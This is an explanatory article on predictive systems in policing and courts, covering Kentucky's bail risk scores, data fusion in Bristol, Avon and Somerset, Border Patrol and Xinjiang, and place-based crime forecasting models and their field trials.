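# Predictive systems in policing and the courts: how much of the decision to delegate

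## From "The Minority Report" to risk scores: what is being delegated

Police forces, border agencies and courts use predictive systems, which use past data to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Some systems forecast where burglaries will happen, and commanders send patrols there. Others give each person a risk score, a number or category showing their estimated chance of a stated outcome, and an officer or judge then decides how to respond. Kentucky has gone further for some low-level arrests, letting a rule determine the outcome without a judge deciding each case. Debate about these systems tends to start from "The Minority Report", a short story older than nearly all of the software.

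### The story and the film

Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956) imagines a police agency, Precrime, that arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. Its forecasts come from three mutants, the "precogs", who sit wired into chairs and babble about events one or two weeks ahead. Machines turn the babble into punched cards that name the offender and the victim, and the police lock the offender in a detention camp before the predicted crime. John Anderton, who founded Precrime and runs it, credits it with cutting felonies by 99.8 percent. He also admits to his new assistant, "We're taking in individuals who have broken no law." Then a card names Anderton himself as the future killer of a man he has never heard of.

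The precogs seldom agree on everything. When they differ, Precrime acts on the version that two of the three share and files the other as rejected data. The dissent isn't deliberately hidden, but nobody plays the tape, and Anderton has to take the casing off a machine to hear it. The dissenting precog had foreseen him reading the card and deciding, because of it, not to kill. Later he learns that even the two matching reports described different futures that happened to end in the same murder. Anderton does commit the murder. His victim is a retired general who plans to read the dissent in public, discredit Precrime and win back the Army's old power, and Anderton shoots him to save the agency.

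Steven Spielberg's 2002 film moves the plot to Washington in 2054, limits the precogs to murder and puts the people they name into a coma. The idea of a suppressed dissent comes from the film, where officials delete minority reports to protect the precogs' reputation for never being wrong. According to a teaching exercise on the film by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the precogs supply only a date, a time and two names, and detectives must work out the rest from scraps of imagery.

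Critics of real policies have adopted the word "pre-crime", and the comparison partly holds. Officials do act against people before an offence, and they did so long before they had software for it. In George Mason University's *'Pre-crime' judgment a thing of the future?*, the law professor Megan Stevenson says that "we already live in a 'Minority Report' state" and argues that risk assessment tools formalize an old practice and so give people a chance to shape it. Judges often receive a forecast without its uncertainty, much as the tape in the story goes unplayed. Precrime can never show that a particular detainee would have gone on to kill, and any court that jails a defendant before trial faces the same difficulty.

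The comparison with "The Minority Report" misleads about what a forecast is. A precog foresees a particular murder, including the victim and the time. A predictive system estimates how often an outcome occurs in a group. If 30 in every 100 past defendants with a certain kind of record missed court or were arrested again, the system assigns that figure to the next defendant with the same kind of record. The figure may be accurate for the group, but it doesn't distinguish the 30 from the 70. The predicted outcome is also usually less serious than murder, and it is often an arrest, which depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does. Finally, a defendant at a bail hearing is there because the police have already arrested him on some charge, whereas Anderton had done nothing.

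### Which decisions already rest on a forecast

A criminal case runs through a series of decisions, and they differ in what they ask of the person who makes them.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | The question | Past or future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Police commanders | Where and when is crime likely? | Future |
| Stop | An officer | Has this person just committed an offence, or is one under way or about to start? | Both |
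| Arrest | An officer, sometimes with a judge's warrant | Is there good reason to think this person committed an offence? | Past |
| Bail | A judge | Will this defendant come back to court and stay out of trouble until then? | Future |
| Guilt | A jury or judge | Did the defendant do it? | Past |
| Sentence | A judge | What does the offence deserve, and how likely is another? | Both |
| Parole | A parole board | Is it safe to let this prisoner out early? | Mostly future |

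Setting bail is "at its heart, a prediction", writes McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions on which the defendant may go home until trial, often a sum of money. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the legal aim as the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's appearance in court and the public's safety. Judges typically decide in minutes. McKay describes a man whom police arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

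To decide guilt, a jury has to determine what happened on one occasion, and the rate at which people with similar records offend is poor evidence of that. A judge setting bail, by contrast, already has to guess what the defendant will do, and a risk score is an alternative to that guess. Using a score to reach a verdict would change the question the court is deciding. A sentence has to reflect both the danger the offender poses in future and the punishment the offence deserves, and a forecast can inform only the first.

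Criminal justice used forecasts well before it used computers. In the late nineteenth century Cesare Lombroso and other criminologists of the "positivist" school claimed that they could recognize born criminals by their bodies, even before they had done anything. Statistical models followed in the 1920s; explicit guidelines for judges, a crude sort of algorithm, are older still. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to McKay. Albright cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that found dozens of tools in use, with at least one in every American state. One of the more widespread, the Public Safety Assessment, predicts pretrial misconduct from nine risk factors. Governments now also use a wider range of records. In January 2023 the British Ministry of Justice began a project that, according to the pressure group Statewatch, uses police and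 government data to profile people who may be at risk of committing murder.

### One hundred defendants

A small invented example illustrates most of the terms that recur in arguments about these systems. Suppose 100 defendants are waiting for a bail decision, and 20 of them would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the group, is 20 percent.

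The software gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and the court's policy is to recommend detention at 7 or above. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released, and that 30 defendants score 7 or above, including 12 of those 20. The other 18 are false positives, people flagged for something that would not have happened. Of the 70 defendants below the threshold, 8 would miss court or be arrested again. The score carries information, since the rate is 40 percent in the flagged group and about 11 percent in the rest, but most of the people it flags would have appeared in court and avoided a new arrest.

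Suppose the court lowers the threshold to 5, which flags 50 people and catches 16 of the 20. It has caught four more people and added 16 false positives. That is four needless detentions for each additional success, compared with an average of one and a half at the old threshold. No statistic can determine whether that is a good trade. Andrew Peterson, a philosopher whom George Mason University quotes alongside Stevenson, likewise says that a system can miss an offender or accuse a law-abiding citizen, and that its designers have to make a value judgment about the two errors.

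The base rate matters as much as the quality of the score. At the same threshold of 7, the software still flags 60 percent of defendants who would get into trouble and 22.5 percent of those who would not. If only 5 of the 100 would get into trouble, it flags 3 of them and about 21 of the other 95. Seven out of eight flagged defendants are then false positives, even though the software is as good as before at telling the two groups apart. This is one reason to be wary of forecasts of rare crimes such as murder.

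An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. If the judge releases 6 of the 30 flagged defendants anyway and detains 2 whom the system would have let go, that makes eight overrides. They help if the judge knows something relevant that the software lacks, and otherwise they may well do harm. (The example cheats in one respect. It assumes that someone knows what the detained defendants would have done, and in a real court nobody does.)

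Real scores can be almost as simple. The one Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay reproduces with their points. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points, by far the most of any item. Prior misdemeanor convictions added 2, as did not having had a verified local address for the past twelve months. Totals ran from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Court officers told the judge only the risk level.

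Two defendants who both have a pending case, an old misdemeanor conviction, a past failure to appear on a misdemeanor charge and no verified address would each score 13 points. If one of them also cannot show a verified means of support, his score rises to 14. The judge then hears "high" for him and "moderate" for the other man, the same label a defendant with 6 points would get.

### Four levels of delegation

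Albright orders four settings for bail decisions by how much each relies on an algorithm: a human decides without algorithmic information, a human decides with a prediction, a human decides with a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule dictates the outcome. Kentucky's history includes an example of each.

Before the state began scoring defendants in 1976, its judges had no algorithmic information. They still made forecasts from whatever they knew about the charge and the person.

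In the spring of 2011, a court officer interviewed the defendant after booking, calculated a risk score, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours to describe the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not have to, and the procedure did not specify what the judge should do with a "moderate" rating.

On June 8, 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. It made no recommendation for high scores. The law also required officers to mention the risk level. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

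The twelve questions and their points did not change that June. Albright stresses that what changed was the addition of an opinion about how much risk is acceptable. Some 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have drawn the line at about 4 points. It drew the line at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. A line at 2 would have pushed judges to grant release without money bail less often, on identical predictions. To the extent that judges gave up any of the decision in 2011, they gave up more of it to the legislature than to a machine.

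Judges seem to have delegated part of the decision. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the cut-off, even though any judge could override it with a phrase.

At the far end of the spectrum, a rule settles the outcome and no judge decides. The rule may use a risk score, but a list of eligible charges would also work. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studies a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The program cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Full delegation therefore need not look like Precrime, because a rule applied without a judge can release people as well as detain them, depending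 on who wrote it and why.

The spectrum records who formally makes the final decision, not how much the system influences it. A judge may ignore every recommendation or follow every one without thinking. The categories also overlap outside the courtroom. Colombia's national police use weekly heat maps of crime to help decide where to patrol, and in their own documents they describe the software as both a predictive model and a recommendation system. Both descriptions are fair, since highlighting an area on the map implies that patrols should go there.

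Much of the research that finds algorithms better than people compares a judge working alone with a rule working alone. Most courts that use scores fall between the two, with a person who sees the score and can still overrule it.

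## Joining police, intelligence and commercial data into one profile

In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed the defendant before calculating a score. Operators of many newer systems build a profile without questioning the person. They use existing records, usually collected for other purposes, from schools, housing offices, banks, traffic cameras and police forces. Data fusion is the joining of separate records into a description of one person, vehicle or place. A mistake at this stage carries into every later score and search, and the officer who acts on the result can seldom detect it.

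### How scattered records become one profile

Building a combined profile starts with collecting data. In Bristol, England, the city council and local police combined intelligence reports with records of housing status, mental health, teenage pregnancies, free school meals and enrolment in parenting courses. On American highways, cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and stores it with the time and place.

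The operators then have to decide which records belong to the same person. Agencies often have no identification number in common, so matching software compares names, birth dates and addresses and accepts a pair of records when enough of these agree. Different people's details agree more often than one might expect. In a database of 475,000 people, about the size of Bristol's, some 16 people share any given birth date if birth dates fall evenly over 80 years. Someone whose surname is shared by one person in a hundred then has about a 15 percent chance of sharing both surname and birth date with someone else, and around 700 people with that surname do. First names separate most of them, but clerks misspell first names and families shorten them, which tempts the operators to loosen the rule. A strict rule can split one child's history into two halves, neither of which looks worrying, while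 a loose rule can give a resident somebody else's arrests.

Cameras produce wrong matches too. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a description of police training that teaches officers to compare the plate in front of them with the wanted plate, for example 34 DTM with 34 10 DTM. Wrong face matches led police in Florida to arrest two men, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. One spent 83 days in jail and lost his job and his car, and his family became homeless. Police jailed the other despite evidence that he had been hundreds of miles from the crime.

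Once records are matched to individuals, software can link those people to vehicles, addresses and contacts. Registration links a plate to an owner, and a shared address links two people. Flock Safety, whose plate-reading cameras operate in more than 6,000 American communities, sells a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that often appear together, as the ACLU, a civil liberties group, has noted. Flock also planned to connect its system to commercial data brokers so that police could "jump from LPR [licence plate reader] to person", according to the ACLU of South Dakota. These links are less certain than they appear on a screen. A plate identifies a car but not its driver, and two cars may travel together every morning because their owners start work at the same hour.

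The next step turns the linked records into features, which are countable facts that a model or rule can use, such as absences this term or nights away from home. Border agents call a vehicle's usual movements its "patterns of life", and a trip may look abnormal compared with them. Someone has to choose what counts as abnormal, and that choice can stay hidden. In their Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) could not determine how the agency's algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

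The combined profile produces a score, a flag or a list of search results. An officer may see a single line on a phone that rests on a chain of guesses about who a person is, what they own and whom they know.

### Searching for a suspect and searching for a pattern

Police first used plate readers to find cars they already wanted. An agency loads a list of plates, such as those of stolen cars, and the system sends an alert when a camera reads one. An officer can trace the alert to a report and check the plate by eye. Sometimes police have a description instead of a plate. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have searched Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times with phrases such as "person on skateboard", and some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

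A pattern search starts without a suspect. The officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the system returns everyone who matches. The base rate matters even more here than in a bail court, because few of the people whose data is searched are offenders. Suppose one in 1,000 drivers on a highway carries contraband, and a rule flags 90 percent of smugglers and only 1 percent of everyone else, which is more accurate than any real rule has been shown to be. Among a million drivers, it would flag 900 smugglers and 9,990 other people, so about eleven in twelve flagged drivers would be innocent.

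In August 2026 WIRED reported that Flock had built a tool, OS Investigate, that makes such searches easy. WIRED's reporters reconstructed the interface from files that Flock's login pages exposed, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. The tool draws on plate scans, police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that officers can edit the tool's 69 prewritten prompts before submitting them.

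WIRED counted 19 prompts that concern patterns, and 14 that need no plate, name or physical description. One looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Another lists vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which could describe a shoplifter or someone shopping for a wedding. A third starts with people police have arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them. The interface asks officers to type a reason for the search, but it doesn't seem to require any particular length or content.

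Flock did not dispute these features. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told WIRED that the company was still developing the tool with a small group of law-enforcement partners, that the tool was separate from the plate-reader product, and that its capabilities might change before any wider release. The company also describes the tool as a way to work across information that agencies can already reach. That is true of much data fusion, but it leaves out the effect of joining the data, since a detective with five separate databases needs a reason to look someone up in each.

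The exposed files did not include the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so outsiders cannot tell how often the tool's leads are right. On 13 August Flock had announced safeguards for its existing products, including a seven-day default retention period and a requirement, by the end of 2026, that officers attach a case code to each search. Those rules suit a search for one plate in an existing case better than a search meant to find new cases.

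### Bristol's database and the children it scored

Bristol's Think Family Database began as an attempt to notice families in trouble sooner. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led the council's team for children and families, explained the idea to Wilding and Burgess for their Liberty Investigates and WIRED investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. A school might record growing absences while the police knew that the same child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time, but neither fact alone might bring in social services. In 2015, a small team of council and police staff moved into a Bristol police station to join such records, and the database opened the next year. It holds records on around 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging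 victims and suspects*.

The team did not ask those residents for consent. It relied on "legal gateways", provisions that let public bodies share personal data when a legal duty such as child protection requires it. At first nobody could opt out, but the council later offered the choice in its tax letters. Officials from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that has since closed, remarked that "Legality is not the same as legitimacy" when they reviewed the work in 2021.

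A police data scientist then led a project to build models on top of the database. One scored children for their risk of sexual exploitation. Barnardo's, a children's charity, supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children who had suffered sexual abuse, and the model looked for others with similar characteristics. Persistent absence from school, a missing-person report, a mental health concern or links to likely victims or perpetrators raised a child's score. A second model, for criminal exploitation, followed in 2019 and used data on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab had warned in 2018 that variables of this kind can stand in for poverty.

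Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and safeguarding staff in Bristol schools could see them through an app. Police used the scores to identify potential predators. So information that a family gave to get help with rent could contribute to a score that police used. Davies says the residents who engaged with the project accepted the use of their data to help them but did not want it used against them.

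The scores got worse when the police tried to extend them to children across the whole force area, which covers five councils. The force sought data-sharing agreements with the councils other than Bristol, but those efforts stalled. To treat every child alike, it stopped using Bristol's council data and built the models on its own records, which cover offenders and victims of crime but not school absence or rent arrears. One council worker complained by email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month were scoring below burglars. Others knew that criminals were exploiting certain girls who never appeared in the results. Another used to check the 30 names on the list one by one, but gave up because it took too long.

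The council judged the models "not fit for operational use" and had stopped using them by June 2023. Around the same time Social Finance, a non-profit that Bristol and neighbouring Somerset had hired to review the project, called the risk scores the project's "weakest element". The reviewers had planned to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept a record of why they withdrew the models.

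Davies says the harm was small because his staff neither understood nor valued the scores. He may be right, but the code and the variable list are gone, so nobody can trace which children received a bad score or what happened to them afterwards.

### The accuracy of the police models

The exploitation models belonged to a much larger programme at Avon and Somerset Police. Wilding and Burgess count at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, failing to appear in court, going missing and suffering domestic abuse. The force's *Data science* web page gives a figure of 40 to 50 since 2013. One of its tools, the Offender Management App, was built to hold data on around 300,000 people.

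The force responded to records requests by releasing more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models that it listed as in use between 2017 and 2024. The reporters gave the scores to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, which is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. The burglary model's precision stayed below 10 percent for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would have been false positives. Several models' figures also fluctuated in ways that Eticas considered untypical of well-governed systems. The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model and that an automated audit had kept running on an old file. If so, the model harmed nobody, but the public record did not show which models were actually in use.

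More recent figures come from Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), a reply to a records request that lists nine models. Three search for crimes that officers have misfiled as non-crimes, and the other six concern people. The last column gives recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.

| What the model predicts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
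|---|---|---|---|
| Child is a repeat victim of violence | 99.1% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Child reoffends with violence | 97.1% | 72.5% | 37.6% |
| Adult is a repeat victim of violence | 99.95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Adult reoffends with violence | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Person is in a repeat vulnerable incident | 99.4% | 90.4% | 62.8% |
| Person reoffends | 99.2% | 75.5% | 33.9% |

The bottom row matches the figures that Wilding and Burgess report for the Offender Management App. If the three figures in the row come from one test, they imply that only about 98 in every 10,000 people reoffended. A model that flagged nobody would then have been 99.0 percent accurate, close to the app's 99.2 percent, so precision and recall are the informative numbers here. For every 10,000 people, the app flagged about 44, 33 of them correctly, and missed the other 65 reoffenders. Three in four flags were therefore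 right, but two-thirds of the people who reoffended went unflagged.

Other rows contain implausibly high figures, such as 98.5 percent precision and 99.6 percent recall for predicting adult violence. Figures that high usually mean that information about the outcome has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it, although the force's reply doesn't show whether that happened here.

The force also published a fourth statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which sums up right and wrong predictions in one number with a maximum of 1. It cannot exceed the square root of precision times recall. For the reoffending model that limit is about 0.51, but the force reported 0.71. The published value is above the limit in seven of the nine rows, so either the columns come from different tests or some of the numbers are wrong.

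The force's safeguards are also weaker than it says. Its website says that none of its analytics assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime, yet in its reply to the records request the force described one model as "Risk of reoffending". It says that an ethics group reviews every project, but a spokesperson told the reporters that the group had never met, because no model had raised an ethical issue. A "bias check app" showed no significant difference between the average scores of white people and people of colour. Eticas replied that this does not test whether a model produces discriminatory outcomes, because two groups can have the same average score but quite different false positive rates.

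John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked in early 2024 whether the app held his data. The force refused to say, then confirmed months later, after he had hired solicitors, that it did. It eventually told him that he had a profile but no score, because nobody had linked him to an offence in the previous two years.

### Border Patrol and the reasons behind a traffic stop

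The US Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), began its plate-reader programme about a decade ago to combat smuggling. Tau and Burke found its cameras in metropolitan Detroit and near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from the Mexican border, often inside the drums and barrels that mark roadworks. The agency combines its own plate scans with those from the Drug Enforcement Administration, private companies and local police. Federal grants pay for some of the local police cameras. For a time the agency could search at least 1,600 Flock readers across 22 states.

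An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, and agents review the flags. The agency has treated backcountry roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. An agent may then tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence that justifies a stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because the stated reason walls off the real one.

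In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. Federal agents knew these details of his trip and had asked for the stop. Officers claimed that a dog had alerted to drugs, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). They held him for more than an hour and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," Deputy Joel Babb said afterwards. Schott's lawyers take the remark as an admission that most of the department's searches find nothing, though Babb may only have been trying to calm an angry driver.

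Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove parcels from South Carolina to families in Mexico, was stopped in February 2025 for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had asked for that stop too. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars. His supervisor said the money came from customers who pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges. His employer estimates spending $20,000 on legal fees to clear Gutierrez Lugo's name and recover the trailer.

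CBP responded to the investigation by saying that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details.

Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. Their work became public in September 2026. Reporters have identified one team in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and one in the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. CBP has 20 sectors and declined to say whether any others have teams.

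Kyle Olson's case exposed the units. Olson was driving across Montana in May 2026 when Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol stopped his car, citing an obstructed plate. Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol analyst, had already reviewed Olson's criminal history and "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and passed his findings to Beck. Officers charged Olson with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. He was taking home to Wisconsin edibles, cuttings and hash oil from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California, as The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports.

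Olson was not suspected of any specific crime before the stop. Beck's account mentions only that an analyst had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", so the officer at the roadside had the analyst's conclusion but could hardly have weighed the evidence behind it. CBP would not say which financial records it examines or whether it obtains warrants for them. It said that "intelligence-informed analysis" helps it allocate resources and identify threats, and that it acts consistently with law, policy and privacy protections.

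In an interview carried by WVIA, *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Mary Louise Kelly of National Public Radio objected to 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox that the prediction had worked. Cox called that "an absolutely fair criticism" and pointed to an innocent driver in Texas whom police had also searched because of a Border Patrol prediction. Neither case shows how often the predictions are right. Measuring that would require a count of every stop that followed a tip, including those that found nothing, and CBP has not published one.

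### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities collect far more data, and a flag can lead to detention without trial. In 2018, Human Rights Watch reported on a police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about people and alerts officials to those it marks as potential threats. The group then obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to access the platform and took it apart with Cure53, a German security firm. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the findings.

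The platform draws on facial-recognition cameras, devices that pick up nearby phones over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the group's earlier findings. During home visits, officials question people and type in the answers to fill gaps in the profile. Outside the app, the authorities have collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

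Much of what the app treated as suspicious was lawful and ordinary, such as avoiding the front door, keeping away from neighbours or using WhatsApp. The system also flagged people who departed from their expected routine, for example by using a phone registered to someone else or more electricity than normal. Officials then investigated, and sent some of those flagged to political education camps. Searching a whole population for patterns in this way penalises people who try to stay out of the data. Some residents buried their phones in the desert, and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the Taipei Times (2019) that this could hurt them later if the system lost track of the phone.

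Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not log in to the platform, so it recreated some pages and inferred others from the source code, and that it did not know whether newer versions had replaced the copy it obtained in early 2018, the South China Morning Post reported. The code is strong evidence of what the designers told officials to look for, but it can't show how many people the system flagged or how closely officials followed it.

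The Chinese government has not answered the findings about the app in any detail. Neither its State Council Information Office nor the Xinjiang police replied to a request for comment on the 2019 report. The government generally defends surveillance in Xinjiang as necessary to prevent terrorism and develop the region's economy. When Human Rights Watch published an earlier report on detention and surveillance there, the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang called the group "full of prejudice" but declined to discuss specific accusations, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). In January 2020 he dismissed another of the group's reports as blind to the facts, though he said he had not read it, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

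### What the agencies can show for it

The agencies' best argument for joining their data comes from Davies, who says that each office holds only part of the information and the danger shows only when the parts are combined. Bristol offers some support for this. Social Finance found that child protection staff made good use of the joined records and the way the database displayed them, and that these could "lead to timelier responses". The benefit came from letting a social worker who knew the family read its records in one place. The scores helped much less. Davies recalls that even before the police dropped the council's data, most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers, and the output largely "told you what you already knew".

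Border Patrol's evidence consists of recollections. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his team in California found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no seizure that rested on plate patterns alone. Both accounts could be true, since an experienced agent who chooses among the flags may do far better than the flags would on their own, in which case the 85 percent figure mostly reflects the agent's skill.

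Avon and Somerset Police stress that no model acts by itself and that an officer makes the final decision. By this account, their system only makes predictions. That assurance means most when the officer can open the profile and spot errors, such as another man's arrest or a missing school record. Bristol's staff could sometimes do this because they knew the children. A highway patrolman acting on a distant analyst's tip can check it only against the driver in front of him and whatever a search turns up.

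## Forecasting where crime will happen

Some forecasts are about places, unlike an analyst's tip about a particular driver. Software divides a city into squares about the size of a block, estimates how much crime to expect in each one during the next shift, and marks the highest-ranked squares on a map for patrols. Because the map names no one, it can't lead an officer to confuse one person's record with another's. But the officer arrives expecting trouble and meets whoever is on the block in that frame of mind. The software takes over part of the commander's decision about where to send patrols, while the officer still decides whom to stop and why.

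### A rate that rises after each crime

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known software for forecasting where crime will happen. Its founders adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains the reasoning. A few percent of a city's street segments account for a large share of its crime because of lasting conditions. One crime can also set off others nearby, for instance when a burglar comes back or a victim's friends retaliate. Statisticians call such a process self-exciting because each event temporarily raises the rate of new ones.

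Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the formula that they tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For one square, 150 metres on a side, it gives the expected number of crimes per day at time t:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θ × ω × exp(−ω × (t − tᵢ))

Here μ (mu) is the square's background rate, the number of crimes per day to expect if nothing has happened there lately. The sum Σ runs over every past crime i in the square, and tᵢ is the day it happened, so t − tᵢ is its age in days. Each crime directly triggers θ (theta) further crimes on average. This effect fades at a rate ω (omega), and the average delay before a triggered crime is 1/ω days. Since exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows, a crime adds θ × ω to the rate at the moment it happens and less every day afterwards. Each square has its own μ,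 while θ and ω are the same everywhere.

An invented square has μ = 0.01, which is between three and four background crimes a year. Its θ is 0.2, so five crimes directly set off one more on average, and its ω is 0.1, which means an average delay of ten days. Burglars struck there 2, 10 and 40 days ago. The newest burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2) = 0.01637 to the rate, the ten-day-old one adds 0.02 × exp(−1) = 0.00736, and the oldest adds 0.02 × exp(−4) = 0.00037. With the background, the total is 0.0341 crimes per day. The recent burglaries more than triple the square's rate, but the chance of a crime there in the next 24 hours is still only about 3 percent. A square with a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime would rank above it.

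Nobody knows which burglaries set off others, so the software has to infer μ, θ and ω from records. It starts with guesses for all three and divides each past crime between the background and the earlier crimes in the same square, in proportion to how much each was adding to the rate at that moment. If a burglar struck the invented square today, 29 percent of the crime would count as background, 48 percent as an effect of the burglary two days ago, 22 percent as an effect of the one ten days ago, and 1 percent as an effect of the oldest. The software then uses these shares to recalculate the three values. The new θ is the average share of a crime attributed to earlier ones, the new 1/ω is the average delay, and the new μ is the number of background crimes per day. It repeats both steps until the values barely change.

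In Los Angeles the software ran at four every morning on the previous 365 days of crime reports, using only the date, time, type and address of each crime. It ranked the squares and displayed the top 20 for each shift. On average, 97 percent of the displayed squares were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there after thirty days, so the software mostly identified places with long-standing problems.

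The model does well when tested on past crime records. The 2017 review describes a 2014 comparison in which the model beat both a map of fixed hot spots and a method that considered only recent crimes. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) reports that, in a test on ten weeks of data from part of Bogotá, a self-exciting model predicted the locations of more crimes than a standard density map. The measure was the hit rate, the share of all crimes that fell inside the predicted squares. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much area the squares cover, since a map that marked the whole city would score 100%.

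### Trials on the street

Old records can't show whether a patrol would have prevented a crime, so three research teams tested forecasts in working police departments. Mohler and colleagues ran trials in Los Angeles and Kent. RAND, a non-profit research institute, evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana (*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, 2014). Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues describe the largest trial by number of districts in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020).

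| Trial | Who used the forecast | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Patrols in three divisions, on 249 randomly chosen days | Crime analysts' maps, on 261 days | Software caught about twice as much crime; disputed effect on crime rates |
| Kent, 2013 | Nobody; accuracy test over 58 days | A crime analyst's map | Software caught 1.4 and 1.7 times as much crime in two divisions |
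| Shreveport, 2012 | Three districts | Three similar districts using maps of recent crime | No statistical evidence of a greater fall in crime |
| Philadelphia, from 2015 | Fifteen districts, with three styles of patrol | Five districts without the software | 31 percent less property crime than expected with a marked car; no gain otherwise |

The accuracy result from Los Angeles and Kent is the most solid of these. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues tested the software's map and the analyst's map on days when officers did not have the map being tested, so that patrols could not deter the crimes it forecast. The software's boxes covered about 1.3 percent of the division, and 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars fell inside them. The figure for the analyst's boxes was 2.1 percent, and the analyst spent up to two hours a day on the task. Even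 so, the software marked 40 boxes a day over 117 days and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every hundred boxes.

According to the abstract, patrols guided by the software also cut crime by 7.4 percent. That figure comes from comparing days on which officers spent more or less time in the boxes. On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime, which works out to 4.3 fewer a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

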